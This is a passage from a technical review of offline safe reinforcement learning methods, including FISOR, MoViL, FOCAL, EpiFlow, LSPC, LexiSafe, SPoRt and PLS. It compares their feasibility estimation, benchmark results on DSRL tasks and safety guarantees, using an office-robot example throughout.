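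The estimate may not settle close enough to the lowest hazard. Suppose drivers in some position braked half the time, with a hazard of −1, and drove on half the time, with a hazard of 25. The ordinary average is 12, and $\omega=0.9$ gives 1.6, which is still positive, so the position counts as infeasible even though braking is safe. Raising $\omega$ to 0.99 gives −0.74, which correctly makes the position feasible. If drivers braked only one time in ten, $\omega=0.9$ would give 12. The estimate varies with how often the log contains the safe action, even though the true value depends only on whether a safe action exists.

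Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this caution on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. The problem is small enough to compute the true feasible region on a fine grid. FISOR's estimate of the region included no infeasible states but left out 5.5% of the feasible ones.

Their own method, MoViL, replaces the numerical value with a sequence of sets. It starts with $K_0$, the set of all safe states, and repeatedly removes states that have no action leading back into the set:

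$$K_{k+1}=K_k\cap\{s:\text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k \text{ with certainty}\}.$$

For a robot heading for the stairs at full speed, the first round removes positions from which the next step always ends in the strip. The second round removes positions one step further back. After $k$ rounds, the set contains the states from which the robot can stay safe for $k$ more steps. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to the feasible region if the dynamics are continuous and the set of possible actions is closed and bounded.

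With logged data, each round trains a classifier to predict whether a step from a given state avoids a violation and ends in the previous set. A state stays in the set if the predicted probability is at least 10%. In the example where drivers braked one time in ten, the position would just meet this threshold. The labels are 0 or 1, so a failure 300 steps away gives as clear a signal as one three steps away.

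If the classifier wrongly removes a state, that state never returns, and the states that lead to it can then look infeasible too. Wang and Zhang therefore do not let a state be removed in round $k$ if it is followed by $k$ safe steps in a row in the log. Without this rule, average cost rose and reward fell on eight DSRL tasks.

On the steering problem, MoViL excluded only 0.6% of the feasible states but included 0.4% of the infeasible ones. Its overall agreement with the true region was 99.3%, compared with 94.5% for FISOR. MoViL's more accurate region is not necessarily safer, because its errors can lead to a crash, while FISOR's only reduce reward.

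The 10% rule also counts lucky outcomes as evidence of safety. If the robot ends up in the strip half the time from a polished landing, whatever it does, the other half of the logged steps still count as evidence that the landing is feasible. Wang and Zhang's theorem about recovering the region from data doesn't cover this case because it assumes deterministic transitions.

### Seeking reward inside the region

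FISOR maximizes reward inside the estimated region, subject to staying there. If the state is outside the region, it ignores reward and minimizes future violations. Each logged transition therefore serves one objective, and FISOR needs no multiplier to balance reward against safety.

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action by refining it over several steps. It learns to imitate logged actions, giving better ones more weight. The usual weight is $\exp(A/\tau)$, where the advantage $A$ is the action's estimated value minus the state's, and a smaller $\tau$ favors better actions more strongly.

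The exponential magnifies errors in the estimated advantages. With $\tau=0.5$, overestimating an advantage by 1 multiplies the weight by about 7.4, so a few misjudged actions can dominate training. Researchers usually cap the weights, but then all actions whose weights would exceed the cap count equally.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* keeps FISOR's way of estimating the region and changes how the policy learns. Its method, FOCAL, generates an action $\hat a$ close to the logged action $a$ and moves it in the direction that the critic predicts is better. The training losses are

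$$\begin{aligned}
\text{inside the region:}\quad & \|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a),\\
\text{outside:}\quad & \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a),
\end{aligned}$$

where $Q_r$ is the estimated future reward and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ set the step sizes. The paper proves that noise in these updates grows in proportion to the variance of the critic's errors, while with exponential weights it grows exponentially. FOCAL ignores logged actions that lead out of the region from a feasible state, so the policy doesn't learn to copy them.

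At each step of a run, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those with a positive hazard value and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it takes the least hazardous candidate. Close to the boundary, it also makes the candidates less varied. When the researchers restored exponential weights, the cost exceeded the limit at several points during training on both tasks they tried. FOCAL is also faster than FISOR because it needs no refining steps. It took 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps with a simulated walking robot, while FISOR took about 18 seconds.

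MoViL's reward phase is simpler. It takes the logged episodes with a total cost of at most 10, keeps the 20% with the highest reward and trains a policy to imitate them. At each step, a separate network estimates the chance that the proposed action keeps the agent in the learned set. If the estimate is below 99%, the agent instead takes the action with the lowest predicted cost among ten candidates. On the eight Bullet tasks, imitation without the check brought the average cost close to the limit. Always taking the action with the lowest predicted cost gave much less reward and, surprisingly, more cost than the full method. One possible reason is that the cost estimate assumes the agent follows the behaviour policy after the next action.

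EpiFlow combines feasibility and reward in one function. It adds a reward target $z$ to the state and learns a value $\hat V(s,z)$ that is non-negative exactly when some policy can earn at least $z$ from there without ever entering an unsafe state. The largest such $z$ is the best reward compatible with safety. If $\ell(s)$ is negative in unsafe states and positive elsewhere, the value satisfies

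$$\hat V(s,z)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \gamma\max_a \hat V\big(s',(z-r)/\gamma\big)\Big\}.$$

After a step with reward $r$, the robot still has to earn $z-r$, which the formula rescales because of discounting.

In training, the network tended to ignore $z$ and learn only which states were safe. Tayal and colleagues therefore penalise it whenever $\hat V$ rises above

$$\min\{V_r(s)-z,\ V_s(s)\},$$

where $V_r$ is the best reward without regard to safety, and $V_s$ measures safety without regard to reward. This bound helps but can't replace the recursion. Suppose the stairwell route earns 10 and always clips the strip, while the courtyard earns 6 safely. For a target of 8 the bound is still positive, because the robot can earn 10 and it can stay safe. But no policy does both, and only the recursion can detect this.

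EpiFlow's first estimate already includes the task reward, so it is not strictly an estimation phase. If the robot's task changes, the designer can reuse $V_s$ but has to retrain $\hat V$.

Tayal and colleagues tested EpiFlow on a boat in a drifting river and on DSRL tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym. They used a cost limit of 10 only to report the scores, since the method is designed for zero cost. On the boat task, EpiFlow had no violations and a reward score of 0.82, while FISOR scored 0.73 and incurred 86% of the permitted cost. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, EpiFlow scored 0.93 with no violations, compared with 0.77 for FISOR. EpiFlow scored only 0.15 on Hopper and 0.10 on Walker2d, two other locomotion tasks.

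Small costs remained on Hopper and on two tasks in which a car presses buttons or pushes an object. Tayal and colleagues attribute these costs to sparse data near the boundary, which can make the estimated reward target slightly too high. The policy then tries to reach a reward it can't reach safely.

### Low-cost actions first, then a search for reward

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, don't estimate a feasible region. Their method, LSPC, first trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the log. This model has two parts. An encoder compresses a state and its logged action into 32 numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder turns the code and the state back into an action. Training favours low-cost actions by giving each one the weight

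$$\exp\big(\lambda\,(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))\big),$$

where $V_c$ and $Q_c$ are learned estimates of future cost. With their setting of $\lambda=2$, an action that costs 0.5 less than the state's estimate counts about seven times as much as one that costs 0.5 more. The model also learns to keep most codes near zero, so codes near zero decode to typical low-cost actions.

The second phase freezes the decoder and trains another network to choose the code with the highest predicted reward. Each of the code's 32 numbers must stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The estimated safe set therefore contains every policy that the decoder can produce from codes in this small range. Near the stairs, for example, the all-zero code might decode to a slow left turn, and other codes in the range to slightly faster or wider turns.

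Koirala and colleagues tested a cautious policy that randomly picks codes near zero and a reward-seeking one that uses the trained network. The table gives both policies' DSRL scores, averaged over tasks and three cost limits.

| Tasks | Random codes: reward | Random codes: cost | Reward-seeking: reward | Reward-seeking: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Safety-Gymnasium (11) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
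| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The reward-seeking policy stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks. The cautious policy exceeded it on Walker2d, where its cost score was 1.28 and the reward-seeking policy's was 0.02.

The reward-seeking policy can be less safe than the random one, even though both choose from the same box and should in theory be equally safe. The decoder turns some codes in the box into dangerous actions, and a search for reward can find them. Koirala and colleagues saw this when they made the first phase less strict, either by weakening the preference for low-cost actions or by estimating cost less cautiously. The random policy stayed within the limit and earned more reward, but the reward-seeking policy built on the same decoder had higher costs. Testing the first phase with random actions can therefore overstate how safe its estimated set is during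 a search for reward.

They also reversed the order on HalfCheetah, training the decoder on high-reward actions and then searching the codes for low cost. Searching within a narrow box didn't reduce the cost effectively. Searching within a wider box reduced it somewhat, but also reduced the reward. This supports learning safety first, though only on one task.

### Forgetting safety during reward training

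Freezing the decoder prevents reward training from changing what the decoder has learned about safety. *LexiSafe* instead trains one policy network for both safety and reward. Reward training then changes the same weights that made the policy avoid danger, so the policy may forget how to avoid it.

Starting from a safe policy isn't enough to keep the policy safe during reward training. Suppose half the logged passes by the stairs are slow and half are fast. The cost advantage $A_c$ and the reward advantage $A_r$ are both −1 for a slow pass and +1 for a fast one. LexiSafe's cost phase trains the policy to imitate logged actions with weight $\exp(-A_c)$, so the policy passes slowly 88% of the time. Given enough training, a reward phase with weight $\exp(A_r)$ would make it pass fast 88% of the time, and the safe starting point would affect only how long this takes.

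LexiSafe's main remedy is to include cost in the reward phase, where the weight becomes

$$\exp(\beta_r A_r-\lambda A_c).$$

With $\beta_r=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the policy is equally likely to pass slowly or fast, and raising $\lambda$ to 2 makes it drive slowly 88% of the time again. So the final policy's safety depends on $\lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier like those in single-optimisation methods.

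The paper describes reward training as fine-tuning after the safety phase, but its published algorithm for a single cost alternates between the two within every gradient step:

1. Update the estimates of future cost and future reward.
2. Move the policy towards low-cost logged actions.
3. Raise or lower $\lambda$ according to whether the estimated cost is above the limit.
4. Move the same policy towards high-reward logged actions, with $\lambda$ penalising cost.

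The repeated cost updates also counteract forgetting. In the example, they would keep the policy at half slow and half fast passes even with $\lambda=0$ if both updates had the same step size. But the result is then a compromise between two objectives optimized at the same time, so the phases are only partly separate.

Updating the multiplier $\lambda$ also requires an estimate of the current policy's cost, which the paper suggests calculating from a random batch of the log. If that means averaging the logged costs, the result is the behaviour policy's cost, and $\lambda$ would keep rising whenever the log exceeds the limit, however safe the new policy had become. The version for several costs has the same problem. It averages learned cost predictions instead, but the network is trained only on logged actions, so its predictions don't fall as the new policy becomes safer.

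LexiSafe's theorems don't rule out forgetting either. One bounds how far the policy from the safety phase can exceed the cost limit, and another bounds how much reward the final policy loses compared with the best one, but neither bounds the final policy's cost. Both assume that the log covers what the learned policy would do, and the data they require grow with the fourth power of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the paper's $\gamma=0.995$, that horizon is 200 steps and its fourth power is 1.6 billion.

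The version for several costs trains on them in order of importance. In a MetaDrive task, the researchers put crashes first and speeding second, then reversed the order. Each time, the agent brought the more important cost under its limit, then the other, and kept both there while reward increased. For comparison, they subtracted fixed penalties for crashes and speeding from the reward. No crash weight they tried, up to 5,000 times the speed weight, gave a satisfactory policy. This result shows a weakness of fixed penalties, but it is less informative about methods that adjust the penalty during training.

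FOCAL and MoViL protect against forgetting by keeping the safety estimate in a separate network and checking it before every action. Reward training can't overwrite that network, but it can still produce a policy that proposes actions the network wrongly rates as safe. LSPC's reward search has the same weakness.

### The same methods in different papers' tests

The table shows the number of DSRL tasks on which the average cost exceeded the limit. It leaves out EpiFlow because the other papers didn't test that method.

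| Tests in | Tasks | Cost limit | FISOR | LSPC | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koirala and colleagues | 28 | three limits, averaged | 0 | 0 | LSPC |
| *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* | 26 | 10 in Safety-Gymnasium, 5 elsewhere | 0 | 11 | FOCAL: 0 |
| Wang and Zhang | 17 | 10 | 1 | 8 | MoViL: 0 |
| *LexiSafe* | 12 | not stated | 0 | 0 | LexiSafe: 0 |

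FISOR failed only on an easy road with dense traffic, where its cost was 1.26 times the limit. LSPC did much worse in other researchers' tests than in its own paper. In FOCAL's comparison, LSPC failed on all four car-navigation tasks, six of nine driving tasks and one running task.

Stricter limits explain part of this. On the task where a drone flies fast between boundaries, FISOR has a cost score of 0.55 at a limit of 5 and 0.16 in Koirala and colleagues' table, with the same reward. The same cost would give an average score of 0.16 across DSRL's original limits of 10, 20 and 40. LSPC trains the same policy whatever the limit, so we can convert its scores in the same way. Its published scores convert to costs above 5 on seven of the 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks.

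At a limit of 10, however, the conversion would put only one of those tasks slightly over the limit, while Wang and Zhang found eight over it. On the task of rolling a ball in circles, LSPC's cost score was 0.01 in its own paper and 1.83 in theirs. Differences in training or tuning must explain the rest of the gap. Koirala and colleagues widened the box from 0.25 to 0.6 on most Bullet tasks because LSPC's costs there were low enough to leave room for more reward. *Beyond Hard Constraints* noted that LSPC was usually trained with access to the simulator.

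The baseline results aren't consistent across papers either. The FOCAL and MoViL tables list five identical cost scores for CPQ, four of them above zero, although one paper gives the limit as 5 and the other as 10. FISOR's reward score on Walker2d was 0.57 in FOCAL's tests and 0.09 in EpiFlow's.

A method's average cost can also be within the limit when some of its training runs are unsafe. On a car-navigation task, FOCAL's mean cost score over three runs was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10, so one run must have had almost twice the permitted cost, as with O3SRL on the fast drone task. The same calculation shows that at least one FOCAL run exceeded the limit on each of three other tasks. FISOR had runs over the limit on at least two tasks.

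FOCAL's average reward was higher than FISOR's in Safety-Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet (0.54 against 0.39). In MetaDrive their rewards were about the same (0.35 against 0.36), but FOCAL's cost was 70% of the permitted limit and FISOR's was 25%.

LexiSafe's average reward was slightly higher than LSPC's, at 0.79 against 0.77 on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 0.61 against 0.54 on seven Bullet tasks. It also used more of the permitted cost, 65% against 15% on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 50% against 23% on the Bullet tasks. The paper treats all costs below the limit as equally good, which is reasonable if the limit is a budget but not if the aim is zero cost. The tests left out car navigation, where LSPC earned little reward. The COptiDICE scores that LexiSafe reports for comparison match those in the original DSRL study, which averaged results over three cost limits. LexiSafe's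 own results, from 250 episodes per task, appear to use only one limit, so the methods may have been tested under different limits.

MoViL came closest to zero violations overall, with average costs of about 0.4 per episode in Bullet and 0.3 in MetaDrive, though it still had some cost on 12 of the 17 tasks. Its average reward scores were 0.56 in Bullet and 0.58 in MetaDrive, compared with 0.43 and 0.40 for FISOR.

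## Searching online among policies prepared offline

The methods in the previous section finish training before the robot moves, so a wrong cost estimate first shows up in deployment. A few trial deliveries could reveal the error, but an unrestricted agent might send the robot down the stairs. Two methods from 2025 limit what the agent may try. SPoRt (Cloete and colleagues) searches only among policies close to one that has already passed a safety test. Provably Lifetime Safe reinforcement learning (PLS) trains one adjustable policy from the log, then searches for the best values of the two numbers that control it.

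### Why nearby policies inherit a safety test

Suppose the designer has tested a base policy $\pi_0$ by counting failures, and knows with high confidence that its episode violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$. Now take one particular episode, meaning one exact sequence of states and actions. Under a new policy $\pi$, its probability is

$$\mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

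If $\pi(a\mid s)\le\alpha\,\pi_0(a\mid s)$ for every action in every state, each of the $T$ action probabilities is at most $\alpha$ times as large as before. The other factors don't change, so the whole episode is at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely. Adding up all the episodes that enter the strip gives

$$p(\pi)=\sum_{\text{violating episodes}}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{episode})\le\alpha^T\sum_{\text{violating episodes}}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_0}(\text{episode})\le\varepsilon\,\alpha^T .$$

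Cloete and colleagues prove this for continuous states and actions too, and their version also covers some changes in the environment. For example, if a worn wheel makes each outcome of a move at most 1.02 times as likely as before, the bound for a 20-step delivery grows by a further factor of $1.02^{20}$, or about 1.5.

One test of the base policy covers every policy within the ratio limit. The search can therefore try any number of them and keep the best, without the correction for multiple candidates that would be necessary if the policies were tested separately.

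The drawback is the factor $\alpha^T$. Cloete and colleagues attribute the bound's looseness to treating every action as $\alpha$ times as likely, although some actions must become less likely if others become more likely. Even so, nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the environment. Suppose the base policy steers right with probability 0.8 at each of 21 steps, and the robot enters the strip only if it steers right every time. It then fails in $0.8^{21}$, or about 0.9%, of deliveries. With $\alpha=1.25$, a new policy may always steer right and so fail in every delivery, exactly as the bound allows. If failure depends on a single turn instead, the same $\alpha$ raises the risk from 0.9% to only about 1.1%.

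### Projection and the training loop

Ordinary training would soon make a policy exceed the ratio limit, so SPoRt keeps two policies. The task policy is trained to maximize reward without the limit. Its projection, the closest policy within the limit, is the only one that controls the robot.

Cloete and colleagues assume that each action, such as a steering speed, follows a normal distribution. If the base policy has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the projected policy has $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the largest ratio between their probabilities is

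$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2(\sigma_0^2-\sigma^2)}\right),$$

and this has to be at most $\alpha$. With several actions, such as steering and driving force, the factors multiply. The projected policy must vary less than the base policy, because otherwise extreme actions could become any number of times as likely. At every step, a solver finds the permitted means and standard deviations that differ least from the task policy's. This takes milliseconds, and if the solver fails, the robot can fall back on the base policy.

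The formula allows only small changes. With one action, the mean can shift by at most about 0.21 standard deviations of the base policy when $\alpha=1.25$, and about 0.11 when $\alpha=1.12$. A base policy that varies its actions more allows larger shifts, provided it still passes the safety test.

The training loop adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm:

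1. Start the task policy as a copy of the base policy, and train a value network to predict its future reward.
2. Run a batch of steps with the projected policy.
3. Use these steps to estimate which actions earned more reward than expected.
4. Make those actions more likely in the task policy, but stop rewarding the change once their probability is 20% above the projected policy's.
5. Update the value network and return to step 2.

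The cap in step 4 stops the task policy from drifting far from what the robot actually does. The violation bound also applies during training, because every training episode uses a policy within the ratio limit, but it applies to each episode separately. In the experiment below, training took 30,000 steps, or just over 2,000 episodes, so a bound of 10% would allow about 200 violations.

### The reach-avoid test

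In Cloete and colleagues' test, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a green circle within a time limit without touching a red one. Running out of time also counted as a violation. The researchers kept episodes short by having the robot choose an action a tenth as often as usual.

The base policy came from ordinary reinforcement learning and had several violations during training. Cloete and colleagues don't count these, and point out that a designer could train it in a simulator or on a robot in a safety harness. The original limit was 100 steps, but the trained policy needed only about 14 on average, so the researchers shortened the limit to 21. A shorter limit turns some slow successes into violations, but it also reduces $\alpha^T$, and 21 steps allowed the largest $\alpha$.

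About 10,000 episodes gave $\varepsilon=0.009$ with an error probability of $10^{-7}$, which corresponds to roughly 45 violations. If the researchers chose the time limit using the same episodes, they were in effect picking from up to 100 tests, but the union bound still keeps the total error probability at or below $10^{-5}$.

They then ran 1,000 episodes at each of several values of $\alpha$. The guaranteed bound rose from 0.009 at $\alpha=1$ to an uninformative 1 at about $\alpha=1.25$. Over the same range, the upper bounds calculated from the new episodes stayed near 0.025. Even the unchanged base policy's new bound was above 0.009, because the new tests were much smaller. At the same confidence level, 1,000 episodes without a violation would give a bound of 0.016, and a bound of 0.025 corresponds to three or four violations. The actual risk therefore seems to have changed very little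 while the guaranteed bound grew more than a hundredfold.

The gain within the guaranteed range was small. At $\alpha=1.12$, where the bound is 0.1, the average successful episode took 13.7 steps instead of 14.0, a 2.1% reduction. To get this reduction, a designer would have to accept a tenfold increase in the guaranteed bound on risk.

Larger gains appeared only at values of $\alpha$ for which the bound is meaningless. At $\alpha=100$, the policy from the training loop finished 14.3% faster than the base policy, and its measured upper bound was still about 0.025. Cloete and colleagues compared it with a task policy that had learned to drive straight for the goal and was projected only at deployment. At $\alpha=100$, this policy was 19.3% faster, but its average path crossed the hazard and it had many more violations. The measured violation rates, not the bound, therefore show that training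 with the projection produced safer behaviour. A designer who wants the faster policy has to test it separately.

### A policy with two settings

PLS can move much further from any single logged behaviour because its policy has already learned a range of behaviours from the log. That policy is a constrained decision transformer, which *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains by imitation. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, here reads a sequence of recent states and actions and predicts the next action.

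At each logged step, the network also receives the reward and the cost that the episode went on to collect:

$$R_t=\sum_{j=t}^{T}r_j,\qquad C_t=\sum_{j=t}^{T}c_j .$$

The network learns which actions came before which outcomes. Nobody knows the future totals when the policy is running, so the designer enters targets. With targets of 80 for reward and 10 for cost, a step with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 leaves targets of 78 and 9 for the rest of the episode. The designer can set a stricter cost limit by entering a lower target, whereas most offline methods would have to train a new policy. *CORMA* (2026) extends this scheme to several constraints.

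Some targets are impossible to meet together. Suppose the best logged delivery with a cost of at most 5 earned 8, and the designer asks for a reward of 10 at a cost of 5. The network could exceed the cost in pursuit of the reward, or keep to the cost and earn less than 10. Liu and colleagues therefore take the highest-reward episode within the cost target, relabel it with the impossible targets, and add it to the training data. The network then learns to respond to such a request with the most rewarding safe behaviour in the log.

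The researchers tested the method on five tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym with a cost limit of 10. It stayed within the limit on all five, with an average reward score of 0.83 and an average cost of 0.72 times the limit. Imitating only the safe episodes also met the limit on all five tasks, but scored 0.71 for reward. An ordinary decision transformer with an added cost target averaged a cost of 4.42 times the limit. Without the relabelled episodes, the new method's average cost was 1.54 times the limit, and it rose further as they raised the reward target.

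### Why achieved values miss the targets

In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduces PLS, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) ran trained constrained decision transformers with a range of cost targets. In some tasks the actual cost was above the target, in others it was well below, and in others it was above some targets and below others. In their benchmark results for a four-legged robot that runs in circles, a cost target of 20 led to an actual cost of about 45. Raising the target to 40 with the same trained policy lowered the actual cost to about 32.

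One cause is luck in the log, which MoViL's 10% rule can also misclassify as safety. If the robot slipped into the strip on half of its logged deliveries across the polished landing and earned a reward of 10 at a cost of 0 on the other half, requesting that reward and cost makes the network imitate the lucky half. The robot then crosses the landing and slips half the time.

The theory behind PLS therefore assumes that transitions are nearly deterministic. Write $z=(R,G)$ for the pair of targets, with $R$ for reward and $G$ for cost, $J(z)$ for the average reward and cost that the policy actually achieves, and $n$ for the number of logged episodes. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for large $n$,

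$$J(z)\approx z+\frac{T^2}{\sqrt n}\,F(z)+\text{bias}(z).$$

$F$ is a random but usually smooth function that arises because the network learned from a limited sample of episodes, so more data reduce its effect. The bias remains however much data there is, because it comes from randomness in the environment and from behaviour that the network can't represent. Its bound is larger where few logged episodes have totals near the targets.

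The theorem is more useful for describing how the error varies with the targets than for estimating its size. In a 200-step task where one transition in 1,000 goes differently from expected, the bias formula gives at least 80 units of cost, while the cost limits in the experiments were 20 and 40. Still, if the error varies smoothly with the targets, a few trials can reveal most of it.

### Searching for targets that are safe

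PLS models the results of its trials with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. It gives a predicted value $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every possible input. The standard deviation is small near inputs already tried and larger further away. PLS uses one process for reward and another for cost, both with the pair of targets as input. It averages the results of 20 real episodes to get one measurement of reward and one of cost.

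The search also needs a cost limit $b$, a list of candidate pairs, and at least one pair that the designer already knows to be safe. It then has two stages:

1. **Expansion.** For each candidate, calculate the upper cost bound $\mu+\beta\sigma$. If a candidate $z$ in the current safe set has an upper bound $u(z)$, add any candidate $z'$ for which $u(z)+L\,d(z,z')\le b$. Here $d$ is the distance between the two pairs and $L$ is the fastest rate at which cost can change with distance. Next, among the safe pairs whose trial might enlarge the set, try the one whose cost is most uncertain. Repeat until the remaining uncertainty is small.
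2. **Reward maximisation.** Within the safe set, try the pair with the highest upper bound on reward. An optimistic estimate is harmless here, because a disappointing trial only costs some reward. After a number of rounds, keep the last pair for regular operation.

The multiplier $\beta$ makes the bounds hold for all candidates in all rounds together. In round $j$, with $m$ candidates and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, it is

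$$\beta=\sqrt{2\ln\frac{m\,j^2\pi^2}{6\delta}},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy. This is the union bound again, with the error probability divided among candidates and rounds. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the multiplier in the tenth round is about 5.5.

Suppose the cost limit is 20 and the robot has so far tried only a cost target of 5. For a target of 10, the model predicts a cost of 11 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the upper bound is about 19 and the robot may try it. For a target of 15, the prediction is 16 with a standard deviation of 3, so the upper bound is over 32. If the trial at 10 goes as predicted and reduces the standard deviation at 15 to 0.7, the upper bound there falls to just under 20, and the robot may try that target next. (For simplicity, this example compares each target's own upper bound with the limit.)

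Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair tried during the search has an expected cost within the limit. After enough trials, the reward is also close to that of the best pair the expansion can reach. Searching over two numbers needs far fewer trials than training a neural network online.

### Nine tasks at a cost limit of 20

The researchers compared PLS with six offline methods on five tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and four from Safety-Gymnasium, with five runs for each method. Only PLS met the cost limit on all nine tasks. The most informative comparison is with the plain constrained decision transformer, which uses the same kind of network but fixes its reward target at the highest reward in the log and its cost target at the cost limit. The table gives the reward and cost scores of both.

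| Task | Fixed targets: reward | Fixed targets: cost | PLS: reward | PLS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, run | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Car, circle | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Drone, run | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Drone, circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
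| Walker2d, speed limit | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The search improved both fixed targets that were too cautious and ones that led to costs over the limit. On Hopper, the fixed targets used only 12% of the permitted cost, while PLS found targets that used 42% and raised the reward score from 0.68 to 0.83. On the circling task with the four-legged robot, PLS reduced the cost from more than twice the limit to 0.77 times the limit, and the reward score fell from 0.47 to 0.41. Fixing the same problem on the drone circling task lowered the reward score by only 0.01.

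The other five methods each exceeded the limit on one to eight tasks. CPQ exceeded it only on Hopper, but its average reward score over the nine tasks was close to 0, compared with 0.74 for PLS.

PLS had an advantage because only it could try out its targets in the test environment. Each trial took 20 episodes, so if a search ran 30 trials, it would need 600 episodes. For the office robot, that is 12 days of deliveries. The comparison doesn't show how the other methods would do if they could run the same number of trials. Trying the plain transformer at even a few lower cost targets might have kept it within the limit on the two tasks where it went over. For a designer who can't run any trials, the fixed-target results are the relevant ones, because they show how this policy performs without a search.

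At a cost limit of 40, PLS again met the limit on all nine tasks. But on the running task with the four-legged robot, its reward score was 0.70, lower than the 0.78 it reached at a limit of 20. Both searches used the same trained policy, so the targets found at a limit of 20 would also have been safe at 40. Either the second search missed the best targets or the scores vary from one search to the next.

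The limit is loose by the office robot's standards. In the 200-step running tasks, it allows a visit rate of 10% if each unsafe step costs 1. It also applies only to the average cost, while SPoRt bounds the probability of any violation in an episode.

### When the model of the cost is wrong

The safety proof for PLS depends on the Gaussian process correctly modelling how the cost varies. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examine this weakness in SafeOpt, the family of search algorithms that PLS builds on. As far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the multiplier used in the safety proof with a convenient constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. In numerical experiments, such shortcuts led to substantial violations of the bounds even in fairly easy settings.

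PLS avoids that mistake by using a proven multiplier, but the proof assumes that the designer knows how strongly the costs of neighbouring targets are related. Wachi and colleagues' theorem shows that part of the error behaves like some Gaussian process. In their experiments, they used a standard type of Gaussian process with settings fixed beforehand, including the same length-scale for the cost in all nine tasks. For simplicity, it treats reward and cost as unrelated. It also has no separate allowance for the bias. If the true cost varies faster than these settings imply, the upper bounds are too low, and even a large multiplier may not make up for it.

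The search is most dangerous when behaviour changes suddenly between one cost target and the next. Suppose the robot takes the courtyard for every cost target up to 14, at an actual cost of about 2, and switches to the stairwell at 15, where the cost is 30. After several trials at lower targets, the model would predict a cost near 2 at 15 as well, with a small standard deviation, so the search would try it. A trained network need not respond to its targets in an orderly way, as with the circling robot whose cost fell when its target doubled.

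The rate $L$ in the expansion rule should guard against such jumps, but the researchers set it to 0 in their experiments. With $L = 0$, the rule as published would accept every candidate as soon as one was safe. They presumably compared each candidate's own upper bound with the limit instead, which leaves the Gaussian process as the only protection against jumps.

The guarantee in the usual theory behind SafeOpt assumes a known upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of its complexity, instead of assuming that the function is random. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to find this limit from what they know about a machine, and their experiments show that setting it too low causes serious violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses this problem by estimating an upper limit from data, with a statistical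 guarantee.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler et al., 2024) proposes basing safety only on a known maximum rate of change and a known maximum measurement error. It reports that this approach was safe and performed better than the best existing methods on several classes of test functions. Engineers can often work out a maximum rate for a physical quantity, such as how quickly a car drifts when a steering setting changes. Finding a maximum rate would be much harder for PLS, because its settings are inputs to a neural network, and no law of physics limits how fast the network's behaviour changes with them.

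Rare accidents also distort the measured costs. If one delivery in 50 gets stuck in the strip for 150 steps, this adds 3 to the average cost. About two thirds of 20-episode trials would contain no such delivery, so their measured cost would be too low by 3, while the rest would give costs that are far too high. The model assumes normally distributed errors, but these errors are skewed.

The search also assumes that its starting point is safe, which isn't certain. Wachi and colleagues consider a safe starting point easy to provide because a designer can choose low targets. Their experiments started with cost targets between 0 and 5 and a range of reward targets chosen for each task. But their own comparison of target and actual costs shows that a low target doesn't ensure a low cost. The designer of the office robot would have to confirm with real deliveries that the starting point is safe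 before any guarantee for the search applied.

Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice. Their plots show that most trials stayed within the limit and that the search quickly returned to safe targets after a violation.

### The limits of the prepared family

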